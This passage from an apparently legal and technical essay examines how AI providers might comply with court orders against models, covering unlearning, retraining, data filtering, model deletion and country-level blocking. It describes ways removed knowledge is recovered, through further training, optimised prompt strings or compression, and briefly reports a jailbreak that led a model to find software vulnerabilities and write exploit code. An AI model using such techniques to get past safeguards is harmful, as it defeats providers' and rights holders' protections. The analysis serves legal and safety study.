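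Yin and colleagues trace the problem to the point where unlearning stops. They measured how strongly each model still favoured the tokens of the forgotten answers. In 41 of 42 combinations of method and model size, that preference ended in a narrow band just above that of a model that had never seen the answers. NPO's brake has this effect in the example of the 20-token line, where the push fades while the memorised token still has a probability of 8%. A little training in the other direction is then enough to make that token the most likely one again.

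Further training is also a risk for models whose weights can't be downloaded, because some providers let customers train a commercial model through the API. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* describes how such training brought back verbatim book text, although those models had been trained to refuse and had not undergone unlearning. Providers also keep training their own models. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) measures how much unlearned material returns after ordinary training on harmless instructions, as well as after deliberate attacks. A provider that has used unlearning to remove the nine lyrics therefore has to test for them again after every update.

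Compressing a model can also bring back unlearned material. To make a model cheaper to run, engineers often round each weight to one of 16 values, so that it takes up only 4 bits. Suppose these values are 0.1 apart and a weight of 0.42 rounds to 0.4. If unlearning moves the weight to 0.39, it still rounds to 0.4, so compression undoes the change. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that changes smaller than half a rounding step tend to vanish this way, and that in some settings more than 80% of the forgotten knowledge returned.

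*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that, on average, unlearned models kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge of the news articles in MUSE before compression and about 54% after it. A provider that tests the full model and then runs a compressed one could accidentally make the lyrics available again.

Newer methods try to make forgetting last:

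- Yin and colleagues add a penalty that keeps pushing until the preference for each forgotten token is down to the level of a model that never learned it.
- *Not All Change Is Damage* adds a stage after unlearning that reduced recovery in Llama 3.2 3B, both after harmful retraining and after ordinary training, even when the attacker could change every weight.
- *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) freezes the original weights and concentrates the change in a small added part, so that the individual changes are large enough to survive rounding.

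These methods reduce recovery, but some of the strongest recent ones remain vulnerable to it. BLADE scores highly on TOFU, but its unlearning still degrades after one pass of training on the forget set.

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more radical design, in which the model has separate components called sinks and the provider can switch off the sink for a particular source. With the Harry Potter sink off, the model relearned the books about as slowly as one that had never been trained on them, while an ordinary model relearned them after unlearning with very little training. This looks like the best defense against relearning so far. However, the provider has to build in the sinks before training, so the method can't be applied to an existing model such as GPT-4o.

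### Why the usual tests are inconclusive

When a tester retrains a model and the forgotten answers reappear, the answers may have been in the weights all along, or the test may have taught them to the model. Feng and colleagues show that the second explanation is a real possibility, which weakens the evidence that the answers were recovered.

Researchers trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. The model then did better on questions about the other invented authors, whom it had never encountered. These authors are unrelated to each other, so the model must have picked up patterns in how GPT-4 wrote the questions. A tester who saw the same improvement in an unlearned model could wrongly conclude that it was recovering knowledge it had been made to forget.

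Prompts can carry information too. One common attack searches automatically for 100 tokens of apparent nonsense that make an unlearned model answer correctly. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a string can hold roughly 1,500 bits. The attack had achieved 55% accuracy on about 1,300 four-option questions, and encoding that many answers takes around 1,430 bits, so in principle the string could have supplied the answers itself. Feng and colleagues also optimised a string on a copy of Llama 3.2 1B that they had trained on the test questions. Putting this string before the questions raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%, although that model had not undergone unlearning.

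The form of the question can also affect how well unlearning appears to have worked. The same kind of attack restored most of a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but little of it when the model had to write out the answer. Feng and colleagues recommend tests that give the model as little new information as possible and resemble how people will use it.

Song lyrics avoid much of this difficulty. Nobody can work out the exact words of the second verse of "Bochum" from the first. If a tester trains an unlearned model on the first verse and it then produces the second word for word, the second verse must still have been in the weights. The tester would only have to leave out repeated lines such as the chorus, and ideally run the same test on a model that had never seen the song.

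### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Bogen and colleagues argue that confusing the removal of training data with the suppression of outputs leads to false promises. Suppressed information may still surface under unusual prompts, and a model may produce an output even after the provider has removed the data behind it.

Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with open licences. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because its training data includes people's holiday photos from Disney World. A model could likewise produce a phone number that its developers had deleted from the training data, because it has learned what phone numbers look like.

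The two goals can conflict. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman must be able to recognise him, so the system keeps some knowledge of the character even if the model has none. Likewise, a filter with a stored list of the nine lyrics keeps them in the system, though the Munich ban on copies mentions only language models and so may not cover the list.

Bogen and colleagues also doubt that unlearning can respect the limits of copyright. No method distinguishes a parody from an infringing copy, and even judges struggle to do so. Removing enough to prevent every infringing picture of Mickey Mouse might also remove other cartoon mice.

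The argument for accepting approximate removal is that many legal duties require reasonable effort. Bogen and colleagues themselves accept that imperfect removal or suppression may be enough in such cases. A regulator could expect a provider to remove specific data from the model and suppress related outputs, without imposing a large fine if something similar still appeared. European law already accepts suppression in one setting. When someone exercises the "right to be forgotten" against Google, the company has to hide certain search results, but it doesn't necessarily have to delete the underlying data.

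There is also a practical reason for this view. Even complete retraining cannot guarantee that an output never appears, as the Mickey Mouse example shows, so a law that required perfection would in effect ban the technology. Ren and colleagues likewise suggest that suppression, rather than true removal, may be enough for harmful knowledge, while data protection law may require stronger guarantees of removal.

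This reply works well for orders about outputs, such as those against xAI, but it is much weaker for an order that forbids storage.

### Could unlearning satisfy a ban on copies in the weights?

The Munich injunction does not specify how OpenAI should remove the lyrics from its models, so OpenAI may try unlearning. The success of unlearning would depend on LG München I's broad definition of a copy, which includes works that only someone with special knowledge can retrieve.

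If a specialist could train the unlearned model on one verse and have it recite the next, GEMA could argue that the song had remained in the model and that the extra training was the special knowledge the court had in mind. OpenAI could answer that the extra training had changed the model, and that the recited verse was not in the unlearned version. The judgment doesn't settle this, but its broad wording seems to favour GEMA.

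OpenAI would be in a much stronger position if its unlearned model relearned the songs no faster than a model that had never seen them, because it would be hard to say what the copy consisted of. Most current methods have not reached that standard on the TOFU benchmark, and the design with removable sinks comes close only because its developers planned for removal from the start. Unlearning therefore reduces the risk that an existing model breaches the ban on copies, but probably doesn't eliminate it.

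Unlearning could still help OpenAI avoid a fine, because OpenAI can be fined only if it was at fault. A provider that had used the best available method, tested the compressed model it runs and repeated the tests after each update would have a reasonable case that it was not negligent. It would also be harder for GEMA to prove a violation, since the model would no longer output the songs in response to GEMA's plain questions, even with the filters off.

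The judgment against Suno raises the same issue for music, where there is less evidence. TOFU and MUSE test text, and a melody has no sequence of words to compare. A model might stop reproducing a recording exactly but still produce a recognisable version of its tune.

### Many orders in a row

A provider is unlikely to face only one order. GEMA represents far more than nine songs, and each new judgment could add works the provider has to remove. The standard methods assume a single request, and repeating them does increasing damage to the model. Lee and colleagues applied unlearning to four batches of news articles in turn, and the models tended to become significantly less useful as the number of requests grew.

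*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) measures this. SimNPO's score for retained knowledge fell by 37.1% between the first and fourth requests. At that rate, only about a quarter of the score after the first request would remain after the tenth. A modified version lost just 3.0% over the same four requests, but its forgetting got weaker each time, and the two versions ended with similar overall scores.

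Successive unlearning updates reduce a model's usefulness by more than the sum of their separate effects. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares requests handled one after another with the same requests handled independently, at a similar level of forgetting. The successive updates reduced usefulness more, and the extra loss grew with each request. A later update can also undo an earlier one, because both change the same weights.

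*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) addresses this by restricting each new update to directions that leave earlier removals largely undisturbed, and it preserves more of the model's usefulness than the methods it builds on. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports forgetting close to that of retraining through five rounds of 80 TOFU examples each, though five rounds is still few for a large service. *FIT to Forget* (2026) considers an attacker who floods a provider with removal requests to make its model collapse. Court orders are harder to abuse in this way than deletion requests from the public, because a judge examines each order first.

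A provider could save up requests and process them together, as *ICCU* (2026) assumes, but legal deadlines limit how long it can wait. Lee and colleagues point out that if two people ask for deletion 31 days apart and the law allows 30 days, the provider must handle the first request before the second arrives. For an output ban, a filter could block the banned output until the next round of unlearning.

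A provider can also avoid the build-up of damage by going back to the original weights each time and removing everything on the list at once. But it then has to keep the original weights, which still contain every forbidden work. Under an order like the Munich one, the archived model might itself be an unlawful copy. If the provider deletes it, each new removal has to start from the already altered model, and the provider can't easily restore a song if its owner later sells a licence.

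## Retraining without the material, and deleting the model

Unlearning is meant to imitate a model that never saw the banned material. Retraining produces such a model, but the provider has to start again from random weights. No shortcut, such as subtracting a song from the finished model, gives the same result. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, explain that there is no efficient way to measure how one document changed the weights, and that every later training step builds on the earlier ones.

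### Finding every copy and training again

To retrain without the nine songs in the Munich case, OpenAI would first have to find the lyrics in its training data. Lyrics websites are easy to identify, but the lyrics also appear in forum posts, concert reviews, subtitles and scanned songbooks, and in misheard versions. Providers also train on text that earlier models generated, and a model that had memorised "Atemlos" may have reproduced some of it in that text.

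Software can search for all this material with the same overlapping windows that a matching filter uses. Engineers then delete the matches, or the whole documents that contain them, and run the main training again.

The retrained model can't replace ChatGPT's model straight away. LG München I describes a phase after the main training in which the model learns from sample questions and ideal answers, and human reviewers compare its responses. The provider has to repeat this phase, the refusal training and the safety tests, and retrain any classifier that reads the old model's internal numbers. Customers who trained their own version of the old model have to start again too.

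### Cost and time

The computing cost of a training run depends on the number of arithmetic operations $C$, the chip's top speed $F$ in operations per second, the share $u$ of that speed reached in practice, and the price $h$ of one chip for an hour:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{C}{3600 \, F u} \times h$$

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses this formula with a top speed of $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second per chip, of which the main training achieves 15–35%, and a price of $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour. Suppose a large run needs $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. At 35% of top speed and $2 per chip-hour, it takes about 400 million chip-hours and costs about $800 million. With 100,000 chips, it lasts about five and a half months.

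These invented figures are in line with published estimates. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts data up to July 2026 from the research group Epoch AI, in which the most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. OpenAI's statement in Munich that a new model takes about six months is plausible.

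Repeating a training run is much cheaper than developing a model for the first time. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million of that going to the final runs for its released models. Much of the rest paid for experiments, which OpenAI would not have to repeat to leave out nine songs. But retraining an old model would occupy chips that OpenAI could otherwise use to train a new one.

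### Training in parts

A provider could prepare for deletions by splitting the data. In Bourtoule and colleagues' method, SISA, the developer divides the training data into separate shards and trains one model on each. The models vote on every answer. If someone asks for a document's removal, the developer has to retrain only the model trained on the shard containing it. The developer also divides each shard into slices, adds them to the training one at a time, and saves the weights before each new slice. Retraining can then start from the weights saved just before the document's slice was added.

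The researchers used 20 shards of 50 slices each. On a set of shopping records, SISA handled eight deletions 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Accuracy falls more on harder tasks because each model is trained on only a twentieth of the data. Starting from models already trained on other pictures reduced the drop in accuracy considerably.

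Song lyrics suit this method badly because they have so many copies. If $k$ copies of a lyric fall at random into $S$ shards, the expected share of shards that need retraining is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^k$$

With 20 shards, one copy affects 5% of them, ten copies affect 40%, and 100 copies affect 99.4%. A ban on a hit song would therefore force the provider to retrain nearly everything. Putting all the copies into one shard would help, but the provider would need to know in advance which songs a court might ban.

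*Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls these designs rarely practical for large language models because they need special training software and far more storage. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) adds that producing answers takes more computation, since several models have to run instead of one. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), most research of this kind splits only the data used to further train an existing model. This does not help remove a lyric the model learned in its main training.

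*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a more promising design. Its language model has a public part, trained on general web text, and separate modules for seven other collections, such as news, computer code and Reddit posts. Each module is trained alongside a frozen copy of the public part, so the modules work together without joint training. A component called the router chooses which modules process each token. Deleting a module immediately removes the influence of its collection, without retraining.

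Adding the modules improved performance over the public part alone by an average of 41% across 31 tasks, so removing one can make the model perform worse. The guarantee covers only the module's own data, so if "Atemlos" also appears in the general web text, deleting the module for song lyrics leaves it in the model. The design would work best for material that reaches the provider as a separate collection, such as a licensed catalogue whose licence may run out.

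### Leaving out a whole subject

Some bans cover a subject, for which there is no list of texts to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering the training data can keep a model ignorant of a subject, in this case biology relevant to weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying only what they filtered out.

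The filtering software first searched each document for terms from a list that another model had written. About 92% of documents passed at this stage. A small classifier could then read the remaining 8% and decide which to keep. Running it took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document containing at least two listed terms.

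The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the subject without answer choices, and the researchers saw no loss on unrelated tests. When the researchers then trained the models on up to 305 million tokens of the missing material, the filtered models resisted relearning it more than ten times as well as models protected by methods applied after training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those methods but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject.

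Rathi and Radford (2026) refined the method in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, with medicine as the test subject. This preserves more lawful knowledge, because a document on another topic loses only its medical passages. The effect of filtering grew with model size. With 1.8 billion weights, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For whole-document removal, the figure was about 1/30.

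*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with unlearning during training. After every 50 ordinary steps, it took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed medical documents. Relearning medicine was then about 20 times as slow as with filtering alone. General ability hardly suffered, but the model got somewhat worse at biology, the nearest permitted subject.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, filtered viral proteins out of the pretraining data for models that biologists use. The filtering worked, and it worked better in larger models, but further training on the missing proteins cheaply restored the lost ability. They also estimate that someone with a suitable data set could reverse O'Brien and colleagues' filtering for less than $100.

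| Subject removed | Weights in the largest model | Further training that restored it |
|---|---|---|
| Biology relevant to weapons (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | Up to 305 million tokens, about $50 |
| Medicine, filtering alone (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1.03 billion | 0.10 million tokens |
| Medicine, filtering and gradient ascent (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1.03 billion | 2.09 million tokens |
| Viral proteins (Maiwald and colleagues) | 3 billion | $47–79 of computing |

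The rows are not directly comparable because the studies measured recovery differently. On cost, O'Brien and colleagues respond that the data may be the real obstacle. Their attack used a ready-made dataset from a project that had cost over $200,000.

A model's ability to relearn removed material with little training matters a great deal for weapons but very little for the nine songs. Anyone who trains a filtered model on the lyrics must already have them. After training on only the first verse of "Bochum", the model could not recite the second unless the filter had missed some copies.

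O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents and fails for general tendencies such as rudeness. Lyrics clearly belong to the first category. The false claim about Campact is a less certain case, because a model that had never read it might still guess that a campaign organisation receives public money.

### Why a retrained model may still produce the text

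Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested full retraining on a small scale in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights and found about 150,000 passages of 50 tokens that it could finish word for word when given the first half. They deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still finish about 40% of them.

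For every passage the researchers checked, they found near-duplicates that the deletion had missed, such as the same standard text with a different name or date. Stricter filters worked better. When the researchers removed every stretch of text that shared at least five consecutive tokens with one of the passages, the new model completed only about 1% of the passages, and many of those were predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. But this filter also removed 31% of the training data, while a ten-token filter removed less than 2%.

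A filter for nine songs would discard far less than one for 150,000 passages. The result still suggests that OpenAI could miss some copies, because a famous lyric has many near-duplicates. It is somewhat reassuring that Liu and colleagues found no case in which a model had produced a distinctive text without a version of it in the training data. If a retrained model recites "Bochum", someone probably missed a version of it.

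In a second experiment, the researchers took short texts published too recently for the models to have seen and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. In one version, they replaced about half the tokens with random ones. After further training on such copies, even a model with 0.5 billion weights could reproduce the original, and larger models generally did better. A leading model might likewise reconstruct a chorus from misspelled and partial quotations, each too short for the filter to catch.

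Models also pick up abilities from small traces of material in their training data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some French from phrases scattered through English documents. In Maiwald and colleagues' study, increasing model size from 8 million to 3 billion weights improved predictions about mutations in viral proteins. Models trained without viral proteins still improved about a third as much, presumably because other proteins share features with viral ones.

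Like unlearning, retraining can't stop a model from using material supplied by a web search or the user, so OpenAI would still need to filter the model's answers. O'Brien and colleagues' models, which were trained on filtered data, answered questions well when given passages containing the answers.

### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, whose app Ever stored people's photographs. According to the FTC, Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and had kept the photographs of people who closed their accounts. It had also combined millions of faces from users' photographs with public data sets to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to other businesses.

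Everalbum had to delete the photographs of users who had left and the face data it had taken without consent. It also had to delete the "affected work product", which the order defined as any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users. Everalbum therefore had to delete even the models it had trained on a mix of user data and public data sets. It could still build a new model from data it was allowed to use.

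The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which it brought in December 2023 and concluded in 2024, went further. Rite Aid had used face recognition in hundreds of shops to spot suspected shoplifters, and the system had wrongly flagged many customers. The order banned the company from using such surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any models or algorithms derived from them. Rite Aid also had to tell other companies that had received the images to do the same.

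The words "in part" could have extreme results if applied to a large language model. Suppose a model's training data contains 10 trillion words, and each of the nine lyrics has 300 words and appears 1,000 times. The lyrics then make up less than one word in three million. Under an Everalbum-style order, the developer would have to delete an $800 million model because of them, and people who use it for medicine or programming would lose it too.

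The best argument for ordering a company to delete a model is that it should not keep what it gained by breaking the law. If companies only had to delete the data, they could profit from collecting it unlawfully and training on it quickly. The amount of unlawful data is also a poor guide to how much it contributed to the model, and the company can't show that contribution because nobody can measure it reliably.

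This argument was strong against Everalbum, whose users' faces were central to its product, and against Rite Aid, where the system itself caused the harm. It is weaker when the material is a tiny and replaceable part of a general model. Paying damages or a licence fee can take away the gain from nine songs without destroying the rest of the model.

Copyright law allows courts to make this distinction. US courts can choose whether to order the destruction of infringing copies. When the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, it asked for the destruction of GPT models containing its articles. German law gives copyright owners a right to have unlawful copies destroyed unless destruction would be disproportionate, and courts must consider the interests of third parties. The Munich judgment doesn't order OpenAI to destroy a model, but its ban on copies in the weights could have a similar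 effect on GPT-4 and GPT-4o if OpenAI found no other way to comply.

### Withdrawing the old model and fixing the next one

Providers replace their models often, so the cheapest course is usually to withdraw the old model and keep the material out of the next one's training data. The provider was going to pay for that training run anyway, so the extra cost is the filtering, which took less than 1% of the computation in O'Brien and colleagues' much broader project.

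Retraining the old model would also be wasteful because the same ability gets cheaper every year. Epoch AI estimates that each year better methods cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third, while chips deliver about 1.35 times as much computation per dollar. Together these cut the cost to about a quarter each year, so matching a two-year-old model would cost roughly a sixteenth of the original price.

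OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany while the Munich case was pending, which shows that a provider can remove a model from its main product without closing the service. The timing is no evidence that the lawsuit was the reason, because providers routinely retire old models.

A developer may also have to withdraw a model very quickly. Perez cites a report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down Claude Fable 5 after the US government's demand in June 2026. Businesses with products built on a model need much longer to switch, and a replacement may behave differently in ways that matter to them.

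The timing of the next model is the main difficulty. If a warning letter arrives halfway through training, the lyrics are probably already in the weights. The provider can then restart training, try to make the model unlearn the lyrics, or release the model with a filter, which would leave the provider in breach of any ban on copies.

Developers also often make a new version by training an existing model further, and memorised lyrics can survive that. A provider that relies on its next model to comply therefore has to train it from scratch on cleaned data that excludes text written by the old model.

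## Limiting an order to one country and reaching copies of the model

Courts mostly have authority only within their own country, while a provider usually serves the whole world from the same model. OpenAI could obey the Munich ban on outputs by blocking the nine lyrics for everyone or only for users in Germany. Blocking them only in Germany would still let users elsewhere get whatever their own law allows, such as longer quotations under US fair use. But this works only if OpenAI can tell which users are in Germany.

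### How a provider sorts its users

Before a request reaches the model, the provider's software works out the user's country and picks the settings for that country, such as an extra line in the system prompt or a filter that blocks the nine lyrics. Changing the weights for one country takes more effort, because everyone who uses the same copy of a model uses the same weights. The provider has to run a second copy and send German users to it.

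Providers usually infer a user's country from the IP address, the number that tells other computers where to send their replies. Internet companies hold these addresses in blocks, and commercial databases list the country each block serves. A virtual private network (VPN) defeats the lookup by passing the user's traffic through a server in another country. The lookup can also be wrong for users who aren't trying to hide their location. A Spanish tourist's phone in Munich may connect through the Spanish operator's network, and an employee in Hamburg may reach the internet through an office in Chicago.

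| Method | What it shows | Who escapes the rule | Who falls under it by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | Where the connection seems to start | VPN users, visitors with foreign phones | People abroad whose connection runs through the country |
| Account country | What the user entered, or where a bank issued the payment card | People who give a false country or have moved in | People who have moved away |
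| Identity check | The nationality or address on a document | People who use someone else's document | People whose document is out of date |
| Separate server | Where that copy of the model runs | Users whom the software sends to the wrong copy | The same error in reverse |

Location errors limit what a good filter can achieve. Suppose a filter misses 0.1% of banned lyrics but runs only for users who appear to be in Germany, and 2% of users in Germany appear to be elsewhere. The overall miss rate in Germany is then $0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.001$, or about 2.1%, and improving the filter would hardly lower it. Running the filter worldwide would lower the rate to 0.1%. For nine songs, a worldwide filter has so little downside that sorting users by country may not be worthwhile.

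### A Dutch order about people in photographs

All these methods sort users by country, but the Amsterdam ban on undressing people in photographs protects the person pictured. If xAI blocked only users in the Netherlands, it would still breach the order whenever someone abroad uploaded a picture of a Dutch resident to have it undressed. Offlimits (2026) therefore reads the order as a worldwide ban on the function.

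Offlimits asked Amsterdam District Court for a general ban that would "in any event" cover people living in the Netherlands, and the court granted only the part about those people. xAI therefore does not breach the order if someone in Texas uses its model to undress another Texan in an image.

The order has a worldwide effect because xAI would risk penalties by continuing to offer the function anywhere. Suppose Grok undresses 10,000 people a day in images for users around the world, and one in 5,000 of the people pictured lives in the Netherlands. At least one breach would occur on about 86% of days, and at €100,000 a day xAI would reach the €10 million limit in about 116 days. Offlimits might struggle to prove many of these breaches, since it would have to find out who was in each picture. But xAI can't avoid them while keeping the function, so Offlimits is right in practice that the order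 reaches beyond the Netherlands.

The ban on child pornography has a different limit: it applies only to acts in the Netherlands. Under that wording, xAI could comply by blocking the material only for users there, but the material is illegal in so many countries that a provider has no good reason to allow it elsewhere.

The judge also had to divide the order between two X companies. An Irish company runs X in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom, and the US company X Corp. runs it everywhere else. X Corp. may not offer Grok on X while Grok breaks the ban on undressing. The judge reasoned that when X Corp. helps spread such pictures abroad, the person in them is still harmed in the Netherlands. But a Dutch court has no jurisdiction over pictures of fictional children that circulate only outside the country, so the ban on child pornography doesn't affect X Corp.

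The order against X Corp. is narrower than the one against the Irish company, which must observe both bans, but it still applies outside the Netherlands. If Grok generates an undressed image of someone from Utrecht, X Corp. has to take Grok off X in Texas too. The order against the Irish company names no territory either, so on its wording that company would have to remove Grok from X in Germany and Britain as well.

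### The US directive of June 2026

In June 2026, the US government instead restricted two Anthropic models by nationality. Anthropic had released the two, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

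On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive, an order of a kind that normally limits the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required Anthropic to suspend all access by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Perez points out that the government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis.

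Blocking every network address outside the United States would have cut off millions of Americans abroad and left access open to more than 20 million non-citizens living in the country. Only an identity check could have separated citizens from non-citizens. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It therefore withdrew both models from everyone and left its other models running.

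Anthropic complied but objected. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and the company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that such a narrow finding should not lead to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

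The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the report with Amazon and the government. It found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The directive therefore kept foreign users from something they could get elsewhere, and it cut off Americans too.

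Access returned in stages:

- On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.
- On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, according to a company notice quoted by Willison (2026).
- On 1 July Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to restore access on those platforms separately.

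Before the government dropped the restriction, Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the reported technique and sent blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. This changed what the model would do for all users but left the problem of sorting them by nationality unsolved.

Another similar directive would raise the same problem. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says that developers and their customers now need to consider internal controls on users' nationality. Such controls are more realistic for businesses, which usually have their employees' nationality on record, than for a public chatbot.

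### Servers in Germany

In copyright cases, the server's location can matter as well as the user's. German copyright law covers copies made in Germany, and Suno hosts its website in the United States. But Suno also used another company's edge servers, which sit close to users around the world so that songs start quickly. LG München I found that some of these servers were in Germany and stored the model itself, so the songs in the weights counted as copies in Germany.

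After the hearing, Suno said it no longer kept any weights on German servers. The court disregarded this because it came too late, and added that such a statement could not replace a promise backed by a penalty. Moving the servers could still help Suno obey the ban on storage, which applies only to Germany, but not the ban on offering the model to the German public, which applies wherever the servers are. To obey that second ban, Suno would also have to block German users, remove the songs from the model or get a licence.

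The ban on training covers acts in the United States, which is unusual for a German court. It rests on a rule for collecting societies, organisations such as GEMA that manage rights for many authors. The rule lets a society bring all its claims against the same infringer in one court, even if they arise in different places. Lawmakers drafting it in 1962 gave the example of a promoter who broke the law in one town after another. LG München I applied the rule to acts in different countries and judged the training under US copyright law.

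Suno objected that this violated international law. The court replied that international law confines a state to its own territory when it enforces judgments, but not when it decides cases. GEMA can therefore ask for fines in Germany if Suno trains on the songs in the United States. To collect those fines in the United States, it would need the help of US courts, which traditionally refuse to enforce foreign penalties. A songwriter who sued alone could not use the rule for collecting societies.

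### Orders that apply worldwide

Courts faced the same choice between national and worldwide orders with search engines. France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined Google €100,000 in 2016 because Google had hidden certain results about people only on its European sites. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law requires removal for all member states, but not worldwide. Google also had to stop users in the EU from reaching the results through its other sites, or at least "seriously discourage" them. The court left national authorities free to order worldwide removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information. Nine days later, in *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, it held that EU law also permits worldwide orders against Facebook, within the limits of international law.

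Canada's Supreme Court upheld a worldwide order against Google in *Google v Equustek* (2017). Equustek had accused its former distributor, Datalink, of selling copies of its product. Google had removed 345 of Datalink's pages, but only from google.ca. The judges thought a national order would achieve little because most of Datalink's sales were outside Canada. They said Google could ask for a change if the order forced it to break another country's law. Google then won a ruling in California that the order was unenforceable in the United States, but a Canadian judge refused to lift it in 2018 because the US court had not said that obeying it would be illegal.

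Blocking German network addresses might be enough for song lyrics under the standard in *Google v CNIL*, because a measure can "seriously discourage" access without being perfect and the lyrics may be lawful elsewhere. But the Munich order contains no exception for imperfect blocking, so OpenAI would still risk a fine if lyrics reached a German user with a VPN.

Undressing is closer to *Equustek*, because a national block fails to protect the victim. The lawyer for Offlimits said that undressing people without their consent is not permitted anywhere in the world, even online. That overstates the agreement between legal systems, as the US appeals court's decision to block Minnesota's law shows. But a worldwide ban on undressing images would suppress far less lawful material than a worldwide ban on quoting a song.

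### Blocking a whole chatbot

A regulator can also stop a provider from serving a country entirely. In late March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. In response, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for Italian users. It restored access on 28 April, after adding clearer privacy information, an age-confirmation step, and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

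The block affected determined users only briefly. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose.

In January 2025, the same authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after DeepSeek told it that the company did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply. The app also disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea, where it suspended new downloads in February 2025 and resumed them in April after changing its privacy policy. People who already had the app could keep using it during the suspension.

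### Downloaded weights and other companies' products

Neither measure affected the copies of DeepSeek's R1 model that people were running themselves. DeepSeek had published the weights ten days before the Italian order, under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. A privacy regulator may accept this, because a user who runs the model at home sends no data to China. But such measures would not protect a songwriter whose song the model has memorised, because a copy can reproduce the song on any computer.

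Suppose a provider publishes a model that has memorised "Atemlos", and GEMA then wins an order against the provider. The provider can release a cleaned version, take down its download page and ask other websites to remove their copies. German courts might require at least some of these steps. In 2016 the Federal Court of Justice held that a company under an order to stop selling a product must generally also try to recall stock from its dealers. By analogy, a provider might have to warn every business customer it can identify, but it won't know who most downloaders are.

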